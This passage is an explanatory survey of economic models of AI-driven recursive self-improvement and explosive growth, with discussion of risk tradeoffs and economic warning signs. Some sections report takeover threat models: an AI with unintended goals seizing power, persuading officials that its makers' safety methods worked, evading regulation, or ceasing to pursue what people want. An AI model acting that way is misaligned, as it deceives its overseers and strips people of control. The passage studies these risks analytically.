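This is the earlier condition for accelerating growth in the economy, with b, the share of fixed inputs, equal to 1. In the software loop, chips don't accumulate, so growth must come entirely from better ideas. Epoch AI cites an r of about 0.32 for the American economy from Bloom and his colleagues, and got about 0.25 when it repeated their analysis. An economy that accumulated machines and AI workers could still accelerate at such values, but a software loop would slow down.

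### Three rounds of self-improvement

Davidson later returned to the question at the research organization Forethought. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he wrote with Daniel Eth, considers what would happen once AI could do all the research at an AI company. Each doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but there are twice as many AI researchers to do it. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 30 days and counts the initial AI workforce as one researcher.

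| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Researcher-days needed if r = 1.5 | 30 | 48 | 76 |
| Days taken if r = 1.5 | 30 | 24 | 19 |
| Researcher-days needed if r = 0.7 | 30 | 81 | 217 |
| Days taken if r = 0.7 | 30 | 40 | 54 |

Improvements get harder to find in both cases. When r is 1.5, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and infinitely many doublings would take only about 145 days in total. As with Roodman's curve, some limit must take effect before then. When r is 0.7, the difficulty grows faster and progress slows. But five doublings would still take only about ten months and make the software 32 times as efficient, so even a loop that slows down could change AI a great deal.

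These rounds assume that doubling the number of AI researchers always doubles the speed of research. Davidson and Houlden allow for duplicated work and a shortage of computing power for experiments. With their median values for both, the three rounds take 30, 28 and 26 days if r is 1.5, and 30, 33 and 36 days if r is 0.7. Progress still accelerates only if r is above 1, but the two cases differ much less in the first few months.

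### Estimates of r

Epoch AI had its best data for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Stockfish's developers test proposed changes and estimate how much each new version improves the program's play. Epoch converted these gains into equivalent amounts of extra computing time and used the number of tests as its measure of research effort. It estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the data are compatible with values both below and above 1.

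For four other fields, Epoch had only an average rate of improvement and a count of the people who had published research. According to Forethought, the central estimates were 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These results look more favourable to acceleration, but each comes from a single data point. The computer vision estimate ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. It also concerns the computing power needed to train a system, whereas the number of AI researchers in the feedback loop depends on the computing power needed to run one.

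Forethought argued that these figures miss improvements in what AI can do, and put r at roughly 1 to 4. It then reduced the range to about 0.5 to 2 because computing power would stay fixed. Five months later, Davidson and Houlden went through the adjustments one at a time:

| Step | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Epoch's figure for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
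| Other methods improve a system after its main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't explore new scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| Ideas get harder to find by about 2030 | 1.2 |

They estimated that r was between 0.4 and 3.6 and gave about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate, at least at first. The estimate starts from image recognition, and several of the adjustments are larger than the gap between the final estimate and 1. Without the doubling for more capable AI, for example, the estimate would be about 0.6. The evidence makes acceleration plausible, but it can't establish that r is above 1 for the AI systems that matter.

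Software can't improve forever on fixed hardware, so Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after the first sixth of the doublings left before that limit.

### Whether experiments need more computing power

AI systems that do research need computing power to test ideas as well as to think of them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs, and nearly all the rest for experiments. If AI systems did far more thinking but the number of chips stayed the same, experiments could become the bottleneck.

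Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this as a question about the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing power. Suppose both have equal weight in research, computing power is fixed and the amount of thinking rises 900-fold. The earlier formula for combining capital and labour gives very different results:

| Elasticity between thinking and computing power | Rise in research effort |
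|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 1 | 30-fold |
| 2 | 240-fold |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is 0.5, even infinitely many AI researchers could only double research effort, and there would be no software explosion. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this elasticity from changes in their relative prices, but Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of 1, so their forecast depends on a value that nobody has reliably measured.

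Forethought gives several reasons why the need for experiments might not stop the loop. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so researchers could run more of them on the same chips. They could also experiment on small systems, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers might also design better experiments, find bugs before a run starts, and end each run as soon as the result was clear.

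Small experiments are less useful if the best ideas work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues discuss work by Hans Gundlach and others, who estimate that better algorithms raised training efficiency 2.5-fold a year for the largest systems but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In an extreme case, an improvement helps only if there is enough computing power to exploit it:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

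where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is computing power for training. If T is 100, raising A from 1 to 100 lifts capability from 100 to 10,000. Raising A further achieves nothing until someone buys more chips. Past progress in software would then owe much of its speed to the growth of hardware, and estimates of r from that period would be too high for a loop with fixed hardware.

AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid progress, thought that having a tenth of the computing power would slow them by about 40%. But a 900-fold rise in thinking, with no increase in computing power, would leave each unit of thinking with a nine-hundredth as much computing power, which is far outside the researchers' experience.

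Training time could also slow the feedback loop, since the largest systems take months to train. Forethought replies that companies could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten the next training run. With a 30-fold gain, for example, a run could finish three times as fast and still use ten times as much effective compute. The AI would improve less with each run, but training time would probably delay an explosion without preventing it.

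### How much progress could fit into a year

The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, but not how fast it starts. Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much thinking in total. They estimate that software would then improve about eight times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a range of two to 32 times.

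They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. These are years of progress at recent rates, from hardware and software combined. They attribute half of that progress to software, so three years of overall progress equals six years of software progress.

The result depends as much on the first jump as on the feedback. If software kept improving eight times as fast for a year, without further acceleration, the company would get four years of total progress. Someone who doubts that r is above 1 could therefore still expect a very fast year. If experiments limited the first jump to a factor of two, the same result would require strong acceleration.

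This approach keeps the research equation and the rising difficulty of ideas, and it allows for limited computing power. It leaves out the rest of the economy and any reinvestment in more chips. Leaving out new chips makes the forecast cautious in one respect, but the approach also assumes that AI research is fully automated from the start and that companies never pause to check what their AI systems are doing.

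### Putting the economy back

In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, the loop again runs through the whole economy. Investment in chips and in hardware and software research produces effective compute. More effective compute allows AI to do a wider range of tasks and companies to run more digital workers on the tasks AI can already do. These workers, together with people and capital, produce output, part of which is reinvested in AI.

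A hypothetical planner chooses how much to invest to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. Building chips or other capital too quickly costs extra, which partly reflects Benjamin Jones's doubts about how fast an economy can replace its equipment. Users can choose how easily one task substitutes for another, add a fixed input such as land, and decide whether displaced workers find other work or leave the labour force. They can also make investors uncertain about how much computing power full automation needs, which may slow investment.

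*GATE* keeps reinvestment, bottleneck tasks and the rising difficulty of finding new ideas in hardware and software, but drops productivity growth outside AI. Digital scientists in the model can't invent better batteries or medicines, although general research of that kind was central to Davidson's argument about explosive growth. This makes *GATE* more useful for studying how investment and automation affect each other than for judging AI's total effect on growth.

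Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, modeled research in other sectors as well as software. In their model, progress in one research sector helps the others, and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together overcome diminishing returns. In one simulation, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years.

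The example shows that partial automation elsewhere can matter a great deal when several loops reinforce one another. No loop has to be strong enough to cause an explosion alone, so an r below 1 for software doesn't rule one out. But bottlenecks will prevent an explosion unless automation advances fast enough, and Benjamin Jones, Clancy and other economists doubted that it would.

### Measuring the loop as it is now

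All of these models mainly describe a time when AI does much more research than it does today. Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate how strong the loop is now. They ask whether it could produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress would keep speeding up without more human researchers or more computing power for training. They point out that even fully automated AI research would not necessarily lead to Good's explosion, because ideas might get harder to find too quickly.

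Their condition multiplies three elasticities:

r × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

The last two terms replace the assumption that research effort rises in proportion to efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI systems. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. With r at 1, research effort would have to double over the same 4.5 points to reach the threshold, which they put at a 15% gain in research productivity per point.

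Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Early studies didn't clearly show that AI made engineers more productive, while staff in a 2026 Anthropic survey reported a fourfold gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At this rate, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by about half instead of doubling it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore found that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough".

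The fourfold figure is probably too high, since it comes from employees' estimates and research also needs computing power. If the true gain were twofold, the rate would be only about 4% per point. But the threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithmic progress is tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled each year, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so 9% would exceed it.

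An average over more than a year may also understate how strong the loop is now. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and Whitfill, in a note for METR (2026), call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. The calculation is most useful for identifying what AI companies could measure, especially how much more research they get from each improvement in AI.

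The calculation keeps the research equation but drops the assumption of full automation. It also leaves out the economic loop, in which revenue from better AI buys more chips, because that loop would be slower. Cunningham and colleagues include the loop in the theory, where "output" can mean one AI company's revenue as well as a country's output. Reinvestment could therefore affect a company long before the effects appeared in national accounts.

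Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be brief. Suppose training a system involves two equally expensive processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process free would halve the total cost, and AI could then reduce it no further. Cunningham and colleagues call such brief accelerations "growth spurts".

The acceleration might also be narrow. AI can practise more easily on tasks where a computer can check the answer quickly, such as programming and mathematics, than on tasks with slow or ambiguous results. It might therefore become very good at improving algorithms without becoming much better at most other work. Software could then improve rapidly while world output went through neither the four-year nor the one-year doubling in Christiano's definition.

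## Why explosive growth and danger from AI are separate claims

A fast takeoff could turn out well. Davidson wrote that explosive growth "would not necessarily be a good outcome", because its value would depend on its effects on human welfare and the planet. Concluding that fast growth would be dangerous requires several further assumptions that the growth models don't contain.

### From fast growth to danger

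Davidson uses the mobile phone to show how fast life would change at 30% growth. The first commercial model went on sale in 1983 for about $10,000, and by 2021 around 3.5 billion people used smartphones. At ten times the speed, that change would have taken four years. If a legislature needs five years to pass and implement a law, the economy grows by about 16% in that time at today's rate. At 30% growth it would become 3.7 times as large, and the products the law regulates might no longer be on sale.

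The growth models describe how fast the economy could change, and the argument for danger adds the premise that institutions wouldn't speed up too. That is plausible for elections and treaties, which require people to reach agreement, but less so for safety testing, because regulators could also use AI workers. The argument also assumes that some mistakes couldn't be corrected later. If Roodman is right that an accelerating economy is unstable, upheaval is more likely, but that doesn't show whether people could recover from it.

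Fast growth could also concentrate power. In Davidson's calculation, land and similar inputs earn about a tenth of income after full automation, and the owners of machines receive the rest. The models have no equation for ownership, so they produce the same growth rate whether a billion people own the machines or ten companies do. Someone who fears concentrated power has to assume as well that a few people would control the machines, and that they could use AI to replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation rulers have always needed.

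To take over, AI systems would need goals that their makers didn't intend and the ability to act on them. In the growth models, an AI worker does the job its owner assigns. People who worry about concentrated power also assume that owners keep control of their AI, whereas a takeover would mean that owners had lost it. Explosive growth could happen with either outcome, or without either.

Charles Jones argued in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) that explosive growth and danger from AI are nevertheless correlated, because AI capable enough to greatly raise living standards is also the AI most likely to threaten human survival. Evidence for explosive growth is therefore some evidence for danger, but capable AI could still produce one without the other.

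### Danger without growth in measured output

Korinek used an analogy to explain why an AI takeoff might not show up in official statistics. In it, humans live on one island and AIs on another, and the two trade. The humans sell basic goods such as oil, and their technology hardly advances. The AIs sell services, and their technology doubles every year. The services delight the humans but make up only a small part of what they consume, and energy gets more expensive every year. Human GDP therefore rises modestly while the AIs' GDP almost doubles annually, and Korinek thinks this could go on indefinitely. After ten years, the AIs' output would be about 1,000 times as large if it doubled annually, while the humans' output would be 22% larger if it grew at 2% a year.

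The humans in this story own the oil, so a higher price enriches sellers but hurts buyers. Whether people would become poorer depends on who owns the energy. Korinek also notes that new server farms count as investment in human GDP. If the AI economy doubled each year by building hardware, measured output would rise sharply. Measured output is more likely to stagnate if AI improves mainly through better software, or if AI systems build things that official statistics omit. The two islands trade peacefully, so the analogy shows only that people could overlook a takeoff.

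In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that forecasters should care about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advances in AI would cause both this loss and faster growth, but the two might depend on different abilities and follow after different delays. Anyone who expects both at the same time has to explain why the abilities and delays should match.

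AI might become dangerous without causing explosive growth if it is too expensive to use widely. Kokotajlo imagines an AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. It couldn't replace ordinary workers at that price, so it would barely affect output. But running one copy around the clock would cost about $88 million a year, which a government or a large company could afford, and that copy might be clever enough to outmanoeuvre its opponents.

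An AI with dangerous goals could win without force by persuading officials that its makers' safety methods had worked and that the critics were paranoid. This could take much less time than designing new products and building the factories to make them. Kokotajlo also considers superpowers that keep their best AI off the market, and he credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with suggesting that regulation might keep AI out of most industries until it was powerful enough to get around the rules.

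Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* uses European conquest as a historical precedent to show that power can shift before economic output does. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output took off only later. Roodman's figures fit this account, since growth was barely faster from 1500 to 1700 than in the previous five centuries. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that growth was already picking up by 1700 and that figures for individual countries are more reliable. Kokotajlo agreed that the output of the most advanced countries is a better measure, because it should accelerate first. He also warned against relying heavily on the precedent.

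Defenders of output as a measure can answer that an AI able to seize power would need many skills that people would pay for. Its weaker predecessors would have some of those skills, and companies would already have sold them. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano called world output a good barometer of AI's other effects, including large military advantages. He expected AI products to take far less time to develop than earlier technologies, so companies could put each generation to use in the months or years before a substantially better one arrived. Kokotajlo reports that his own post did not persuade Christiano.

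Kokotajlo thought that growth would speed up only once companies had automated perhaps 30% of human tasks, and that AI might by then have the skills for a takeover. But automation on that scale would be easy to notice. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, the earlier bottleneck formula implies that output rises by 43% if AI does 30% of tasks in unlimited quantities. If this gain were spread over five years, total growth would rise from 3% to about 10% a year, just above the 9% that Kokotajlo counts as a noticeable acceleration. If it were spread over ten years, total growth would be only about 7% a year. Growth might even slow at first, as Matthew Barnett pointed out in a comment on the post, because firms have to pay for restructuring before a new technology helps them.

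Output is therefore a reasonable warning sign if companies adopt AI quickly and forecasters watch for modest changes, but a poor one if forecasters wait for 30% growth. Kokotajlo considered the market value of leading AI companies a significantly better measure than world output.

### Growth without loss of control

Erdil and Besiroglu expect explosive growth but don't share the usual fears about AI. They left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who has invested in Mechanize, interviewed them in 2025. In their 2023 review, they had warned against high confidence in explosive growth, but Patel wrote in his introduction that they were convinced it was coming. He also wrote that they found an intelligence explosion implausible and rejected the whole framing of "alignment", the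 problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

In the interview, Besiroglu compared talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the industrial revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities. He expected AI to speed up growth through many industries improving together, too. He doubted that better reasoning alone would be enough, partly because AI researchers also need computing power for experiments. Erdil expected AI that could do all remote work around 2045, and Besiroglu expected it about five years sooner.

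In an Epoch AI podcast, Erdil and Barnett said they expected most of AI's value to come from vast amounts of ordinary work, such as extracting resources, manufacturing and maintenance, and little of it from brilliant AI scientists in a data centre. Barnett was 70–80% sure that AI as good as people at everything, and cheap enough to run, would push economic growth above 30% a year.

If they are right, no laboratory could race far ahead of the rest of the world using software alone, so a sudden takeover by one system would be less likely. Other dangers would remain. People could gradually hand work over to AI systems until the economy could no longer run without them, and a small group could own most of the machines.

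In his review of Davidson's report, Paul Gaggl calculated how long explosive growth could last, assuming that humans were still "in charge" and owned all the output. He then asked why anyone should believe that they would be. If AI produced the ideas behind the growth, it might at some point have the idea of ignoring what people want. Nobody could then be sure that it would keep looking for ideas that increased growth instead of pursuing something else it cared about. Davidson's published reply addressed other points in the review but not this one.

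Gaggl's question reverses the usual argument, because losing control of AI could end the growth people had expected from it. A forecast of several decades of explosive growth therefore depends partly on people keeping control, or on AI systems having their own reason to produce the same goods.

The table compares what several authors have written about growth and about loss of control.

| Author | Explosive growth | Loss of control to AI | Where stated |
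|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Expects growth to accelerate, probably after the point of no return | A main danger | His 2020 post and later comments on it |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Expect it | Reject the usual alignment framing | Interview with Patel |
| Davidson | Plausible but far from certain | Gives no estimate | His 2021 growth report |
| Gaggl | Conceivable for a few decades | Asks why humans would stay in charge | His review of Davidson's report |
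| Korinek | Possible, but stagnant measured output is a central scenario | Not discussed, though living standards might fall | His review of Davidson's report |
| Charles Jones | Possible | Serious enough to weigh against growth, with no estimate | *The A.I. Dilemma* |

### Weighing growth against extinction

Someone who expects AI to bring both rapid growth and a risk of extinction still has to decide whether the growth is worth the risk. Charles Jones built two simple models of this choice in *The AI Dilemma* (2024).

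In the first model, people choose how long to use an AI that raises consumption at a rate g and has a probability δ of killing everyone each year. They should continue as long as

δ × v ≤ g

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The left side is the expected loss from another year of use, and the right side is the gain. For the United States, Jones values a year of life at about $250,000 and puts consumption per person at about $40,000, so v is about 6.

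Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10% a year. If the annual risk of extinction is 1%, people should use it until v reaches 10. If the risk is 2%, they should stop once v exceeds 5. Since v is already 6, they should never start. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up", but with them, two people who share a growth forecast can reach opposite conclusions about whether to use AI because they disagree slightly about the danger.

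The value of life rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from extra consumption. How fast it rises depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ (gamma). Each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being when γ is 1, but only half as much as the previous doubling when γ is 2.

With an annual risk of 1%, γ makes an enormous difference. If it is 1, v grows so slowly that people should use the AI for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction would be about one in three. If γ is 2, the value of life is

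v = 7c − 1

where c is consumption relative to today's American average. It reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or about 1.57. People should therefore stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction. Most of the economic research that Jones draws on uses values of γ of 1 or more.

The same formula shows why rich and poor people might disagree. For someone who consumes half the American average, v is 2.5, so even an annual risk of 2% would be worth taking at first.

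Jones's second model asks how large a one-time risk people should accept to get the AI's benefits. With γ at 2, well-being in any year is 7 − 1/c. It is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even infinite consumption would make life only a sixth better. When consumption grows at a rate g, the total value of the future is

7/r − 1/(r + g)

where r is 2%, made up of a 1% discount rate and a 1% chance of dying each year. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and the future is worth 350 − 25, or 325. The table gives Jones's risk limits alongside the values that this formula implies.

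| What AI brings if humanity survives | Value of the future | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 342 | 4.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 350 | 7.1% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 458 | 29.0% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 467 | 30.4% |

Infinite consumption adds only 25 to the value of the future, because well-being is already close to its ceiling. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years and lowers r to 1.5%, which raises the first term in the formula from 350 to 467. Longer lives add years of well-being, and the ceiling doesn't limit the number of years. Jones notes that mortality and extinction are "in the same units", since both concern the chance of being alive.

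The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends much more on medicine than on growth. A forecast of 30% growth doesn't show that AI would halve the death rate, and medicine might advance a lot while the rest of the economy grew slowly.

These limits also depend on debatable ethical assumptions. The model treats a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, although Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse. It also counts the well-being of people not yet born. When he gives more weight to the future, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI brings only infinite consumption, but rises to 91.2% if AI also halves the death rate. Few people would accept a risk that high, which is a good reason to distrust how the model adds up lives.

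Neither model includes the option to wait while researchers make AI safer, an omission that Jones acknowledges. Tom Houlden extended *The AI Dilemma* to consider pauses. In August 2025 he reported that his code had contained an error, and that in a corrected version a pause was the best choice in some cases.

A simple calculation with Jones's second model shows how much waiting can matter. Suppose AI would bring 10% growth and halve the death rate, but using it now carried a 20% risk of extinction. Using it now would be worth 0.8 × 458, or 366, compared with 325 for never using it. If ten years of safety research could cut the risk to 2%, waiting and then using it would be worth about 424.

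## What an approaching growth explosion should look like in economic data

Any plan to wait until AI is safer depends on knowing how much time is left. Explosive growth would be hard to miss once it began, so economists have looked for earlier signs in fast-growing industries, national accounts and bond prices.

### Fast sectors before fast economies

Davidson considered the objection that if the world economy were soon to grow 30% a year, some sector able to dominate it should already be growing about that fast. Manufacturing grew much faster than other sectors before the industrial revolution noticeably affected GDP, but in 2021 no sector was growing at anywhere near 30%.

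Suppose a sector produces 1% of output and grows by 30% a year, while everything else grows by 3%. After ten years it produces about 9% of output, and total growth has risen only from 3.3% to 5.5%. After 20 years it produces just over half, and total growth is 17%. Anyone watching the sector would have had two decades of warning, much more than someone watching only GDP.

Davidson found the objection partly convincing. The missing signs made him somewhat sceptical of explosive growth within about two decades, but he thought they were weak evidence about later decades, because he didn't know how early the signs should appear or what they would look like. He also thought machine learning might be an early sign. One market forecast predicted that sales of deep-learning products would grow by 42% a year from 2017 to 2023, an eightfold increase. Many small sectors grow that fast for a while and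 never affect the world economy, but machine learning might be different because it could eventually automate a large amount of mental work.

He expected data on machine learning to give the most warning, followed by data on the whole information technology sector, then national figures such as productivity, and finally GDP. This ranking is sensible, but the earliest signals are also the most likely to be false alarms.

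### Nordhaus's scoreboard

William Nordhaus wanted a "running scoreboard" to show whether growth was slowing, holding steady or accelerating. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), he defined a singularity as growth of more than 20% a year. He argued that cheap computing could cause one only if information could easily replace labour, energy and other scarce inputs.

He tested this on American data, once for what people buy and six times for how firms produce it.

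| Sign of acceleration | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People spend more of their money on goods whose prices fall fastest | They spent slightly less, across 89 categories from 1929 to 2012 | Negative |
| Capital easily replaces labour (elasticity above 1) | The elasticity is close to 1 and could be on either side | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
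| Capital's share of income rises | It rose by almost 0.5 points a year after 2000 | Positive |
| Capital grows ever faster than output | Capital fell slowly relative to output after 1960 | Negative |
| Computers, software and similar assets make up more of all capital | Their share rose, with especially strong growth in intellectual property | Positive |
| Productivity accelerates in industries that use computers | It did not accelerate broadly | Negative |

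The last test checks whether official statistics miss the benefits of new technology. If computers were improving much faster than the statistics show, the industries that use them should appear to become more productive for reasons the data don't explain.

Davidson also counts seven tests in the version Nordhaus published in 2021, and he too reports two slightly positive results. His list is a little different because it includes real wages and the price of capital.

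The date near 2100 comes from extrapolating capital's share of income. Nordhaus simulated an economy with a constant number of workers, machines that improve by 10% a year and an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 1.25. In the simulation, growth passed 20% at about the time capital's share passed 80%. The actual share was about 40% in 2015 and had been rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, so closing the 40-point gap would take 85 years. Nordhaus gave a margin of 20 years either way, depending on which years he used to measure the trend. Extrapolating the trend in information capital gave a date more than a century away.

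Davidson rightly calls such an extrapolation naive. In the simulated economy, the share doesn't rise in a straight line but follows

capital's share / labour's share = constant × (effective capital / labour)^((σ−1)/σ)

where effective capital is the quantity of machines multiplied by how good they are, and σ is the elasticity. With σ at 1.25, the exponent is 0.2. Going from 40% to 80% raises the ratio on the left sixfold, so effective capital per worker has to rise by 6^5, or about 7,800-fold. That takes 13 doublings. If effective capital grows by 13% a year, they take about 73 years, but if it doubles every year, they take 13. The extrapolation therefore assumes that machines won't improve or multiply faster than they did after 2000, which is exactly what someone who expects an explosion would dispute.

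Nordhaus's results lowered Davidson's probability of explosive growth by 2040 but hardly changed it for 2050–2100. Davidson cited the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who argued that a technology's economic effects can lag decades behind the best examples of it. This argument is a good defense of the later dates, but it also makes explosive growth by 2040 harder to believe.

### The scoreboard in late 2026

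American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The annual rate is how much output would grow if the quarter's pace continued for a year. Output rose by about 1.1% in the quarter itself. The bureau's first estimate, a month earlier, was an annual rate of 3.4%, and a revision that large is a good reason not to read much into one quarter.

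The United States produces roughly a quarter of world output, so if it grew by 4.3% a year instead of 2%, world growth would rise by only about 0.6 percentage points. Davidson estimated that the world economy grew by about 3.5% a year over the two decades before his report, so even a sustained American boom would leave world growth far below his threshold for explosive growth.

Productivity data are slightly more encouraging than they were for Nordhaus. American output per hour rose by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. It has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), which draws on the official release. But Nordhaus's test requires growth that keeps rising, and one faster period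 after a slow one doesn't establish that. Manufacturing is one of the places where acceleration ought to appear, because Davidson's scenario requires factories to build machines and robots much faster, but manufacturing productivity rose at an annual rate of only 0.3% in the third quarter.

Labour's share of output in American business fell to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. That leaves 47% for all other income, which is how Nordhaus defined capital's share. Some of that 47% is depreciation or the earnings of the self-employed, and other definitions give lower figures, such as the 42% for 2023 that Jones and Tonetti used.

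At 0.47 points a year, the share would go from 47% to 80% in 70 years, so naive extrapolation still gives a date of about 2097. In Nordhaus's simulated economy, the remaining distance has shrunk from 13 to 11 doublings of effective capital. The trend has continued without clearly speeding up. It could also have causes unrelated to AI, and Nordhaus warned that housing and data errors might explain much of the earlier rise.

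Investment has changed more visibly. The Bureau of Economic Analysis attributed the faster growth mainly to investment and government spending. In RTTNews' *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026), Michael Pearce, an economist at the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, linked it to the AI boom. He expected growth in 2027 to depend increasingly on capital spending, driven by AI, defence and companies restocking inventories.

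Spending on data centres adds to GDP before AI has made anything cheaper. Suppose the largest technology companies raise their annual spending on data centres by $300 billion. In an economy of about $30 trillion, this raises growth by up to one percentage point for a year, and by less if some of the money goes to imported chips. To add another point the next year, the companies would have to raise their spending by a further $300 billion or more. If they kept it at the new level, the boost to growth would disappear. An investment boom shows that companies expect AI to be valuable, but the boom's effect on growth can't last unless AI also makes the rest of the economy more productive.

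### How many doublings AI revenue needs

The sector objection is easiest to apply to AI companies' own sales. Suppose AI developers together sell $150 billion of services a year in a world economy of about $120 trillion. Their share of world output is about 0.1%. The table shows what happens if their sales double every year while everything else grows by 3%.

| Doublings | AI sales | Share of world output | World growth over the next year |
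|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $150 billion | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| 3 | $1.2 trillion | 0.9% | 3.9% |
| 6 | $9.6 trillion | 6.3% | 9.1% |
| 9 | $77 trillion | 33% | 35% |

World growth barely changes for the first three years, then takes less than six more to pass 30%. Someone looking only at world output would notice almost nothing until the process was a third complete.

The starting figure can be rough. AI companies often announce annualized revenue, meaning one month's sales multiplied by 12, and press reports may rely on unnamed sources. But if the true figure were half or twice as large, every date in the table would move by only one year. Whether sales can keep doubling matters far more. Few industries double their sales nine years in a row, and an industry already selling $10 trillion of services would need vast amounts of energy and equipment to double again.

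The table also overstates AI's contribution to growth in two ways. Some sales replace work that companies already pay people to do, so the gain to the economy is smaller than the revenue until those workers find other work. AI developers also buy chips and computing from other companies, and GDP counts only the value that each company adds. But sales understate the benefits if competition makes AI very cheap. A company that pays $1,000 for AI that does $50,000 worth of work keeps most of the value, which shows up in its own output. Productivity in the industries that use AI is therefore an important second check on the revenue figures.

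### What long-term interest rates would show

Financial markets could give the longest warning, because investors make money by anticipating the future. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that interest rates should rise whether investors expect AI to make everyone rich or to kill everyone. People who expect to be much richer have little reason to save, since an extra dollar will mean less to them later, and people who expect to die have no reason to save. Borrowers must then offer higher rates to attract lenders.

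In the simplest textbook version, the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is

r = ρ + γg + δ

where ρ is people's impatience, g is expected growth in consumption and δ is the annual chance of extinction. As in Charles Jones's models, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If everyone expected 30% growth from now on, it would be 31%.

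Chow and his co-authors checked the link between real interest rates and growth using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. When real rates were higher, the economy tended to grow faster over the next 10 to 20 years. They found a similar link using inflation forecasts from 89 countries. The four-country evidence covers only a few decades, and the 10-to-20-year periods overlap, so it contains far fewer independent cases than data points. None of the evidence, from either source, includes growth anywhere near 30%.

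In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices reflect what investors know.) They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

The argument is much stronger against near-certainty than against a moderate probability. The table uses the same values of ρ and γ for a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years. In the explosive case, growth is 2% for 20 years and then 30% for 10 years. Otherwise it stays at 2%.

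| Probability within 30 years | Rise in the rate if the event is explosive growth | Rise if the event is extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 points | 0.4 points |
| 30% | 1.1 points | 1.2 points |
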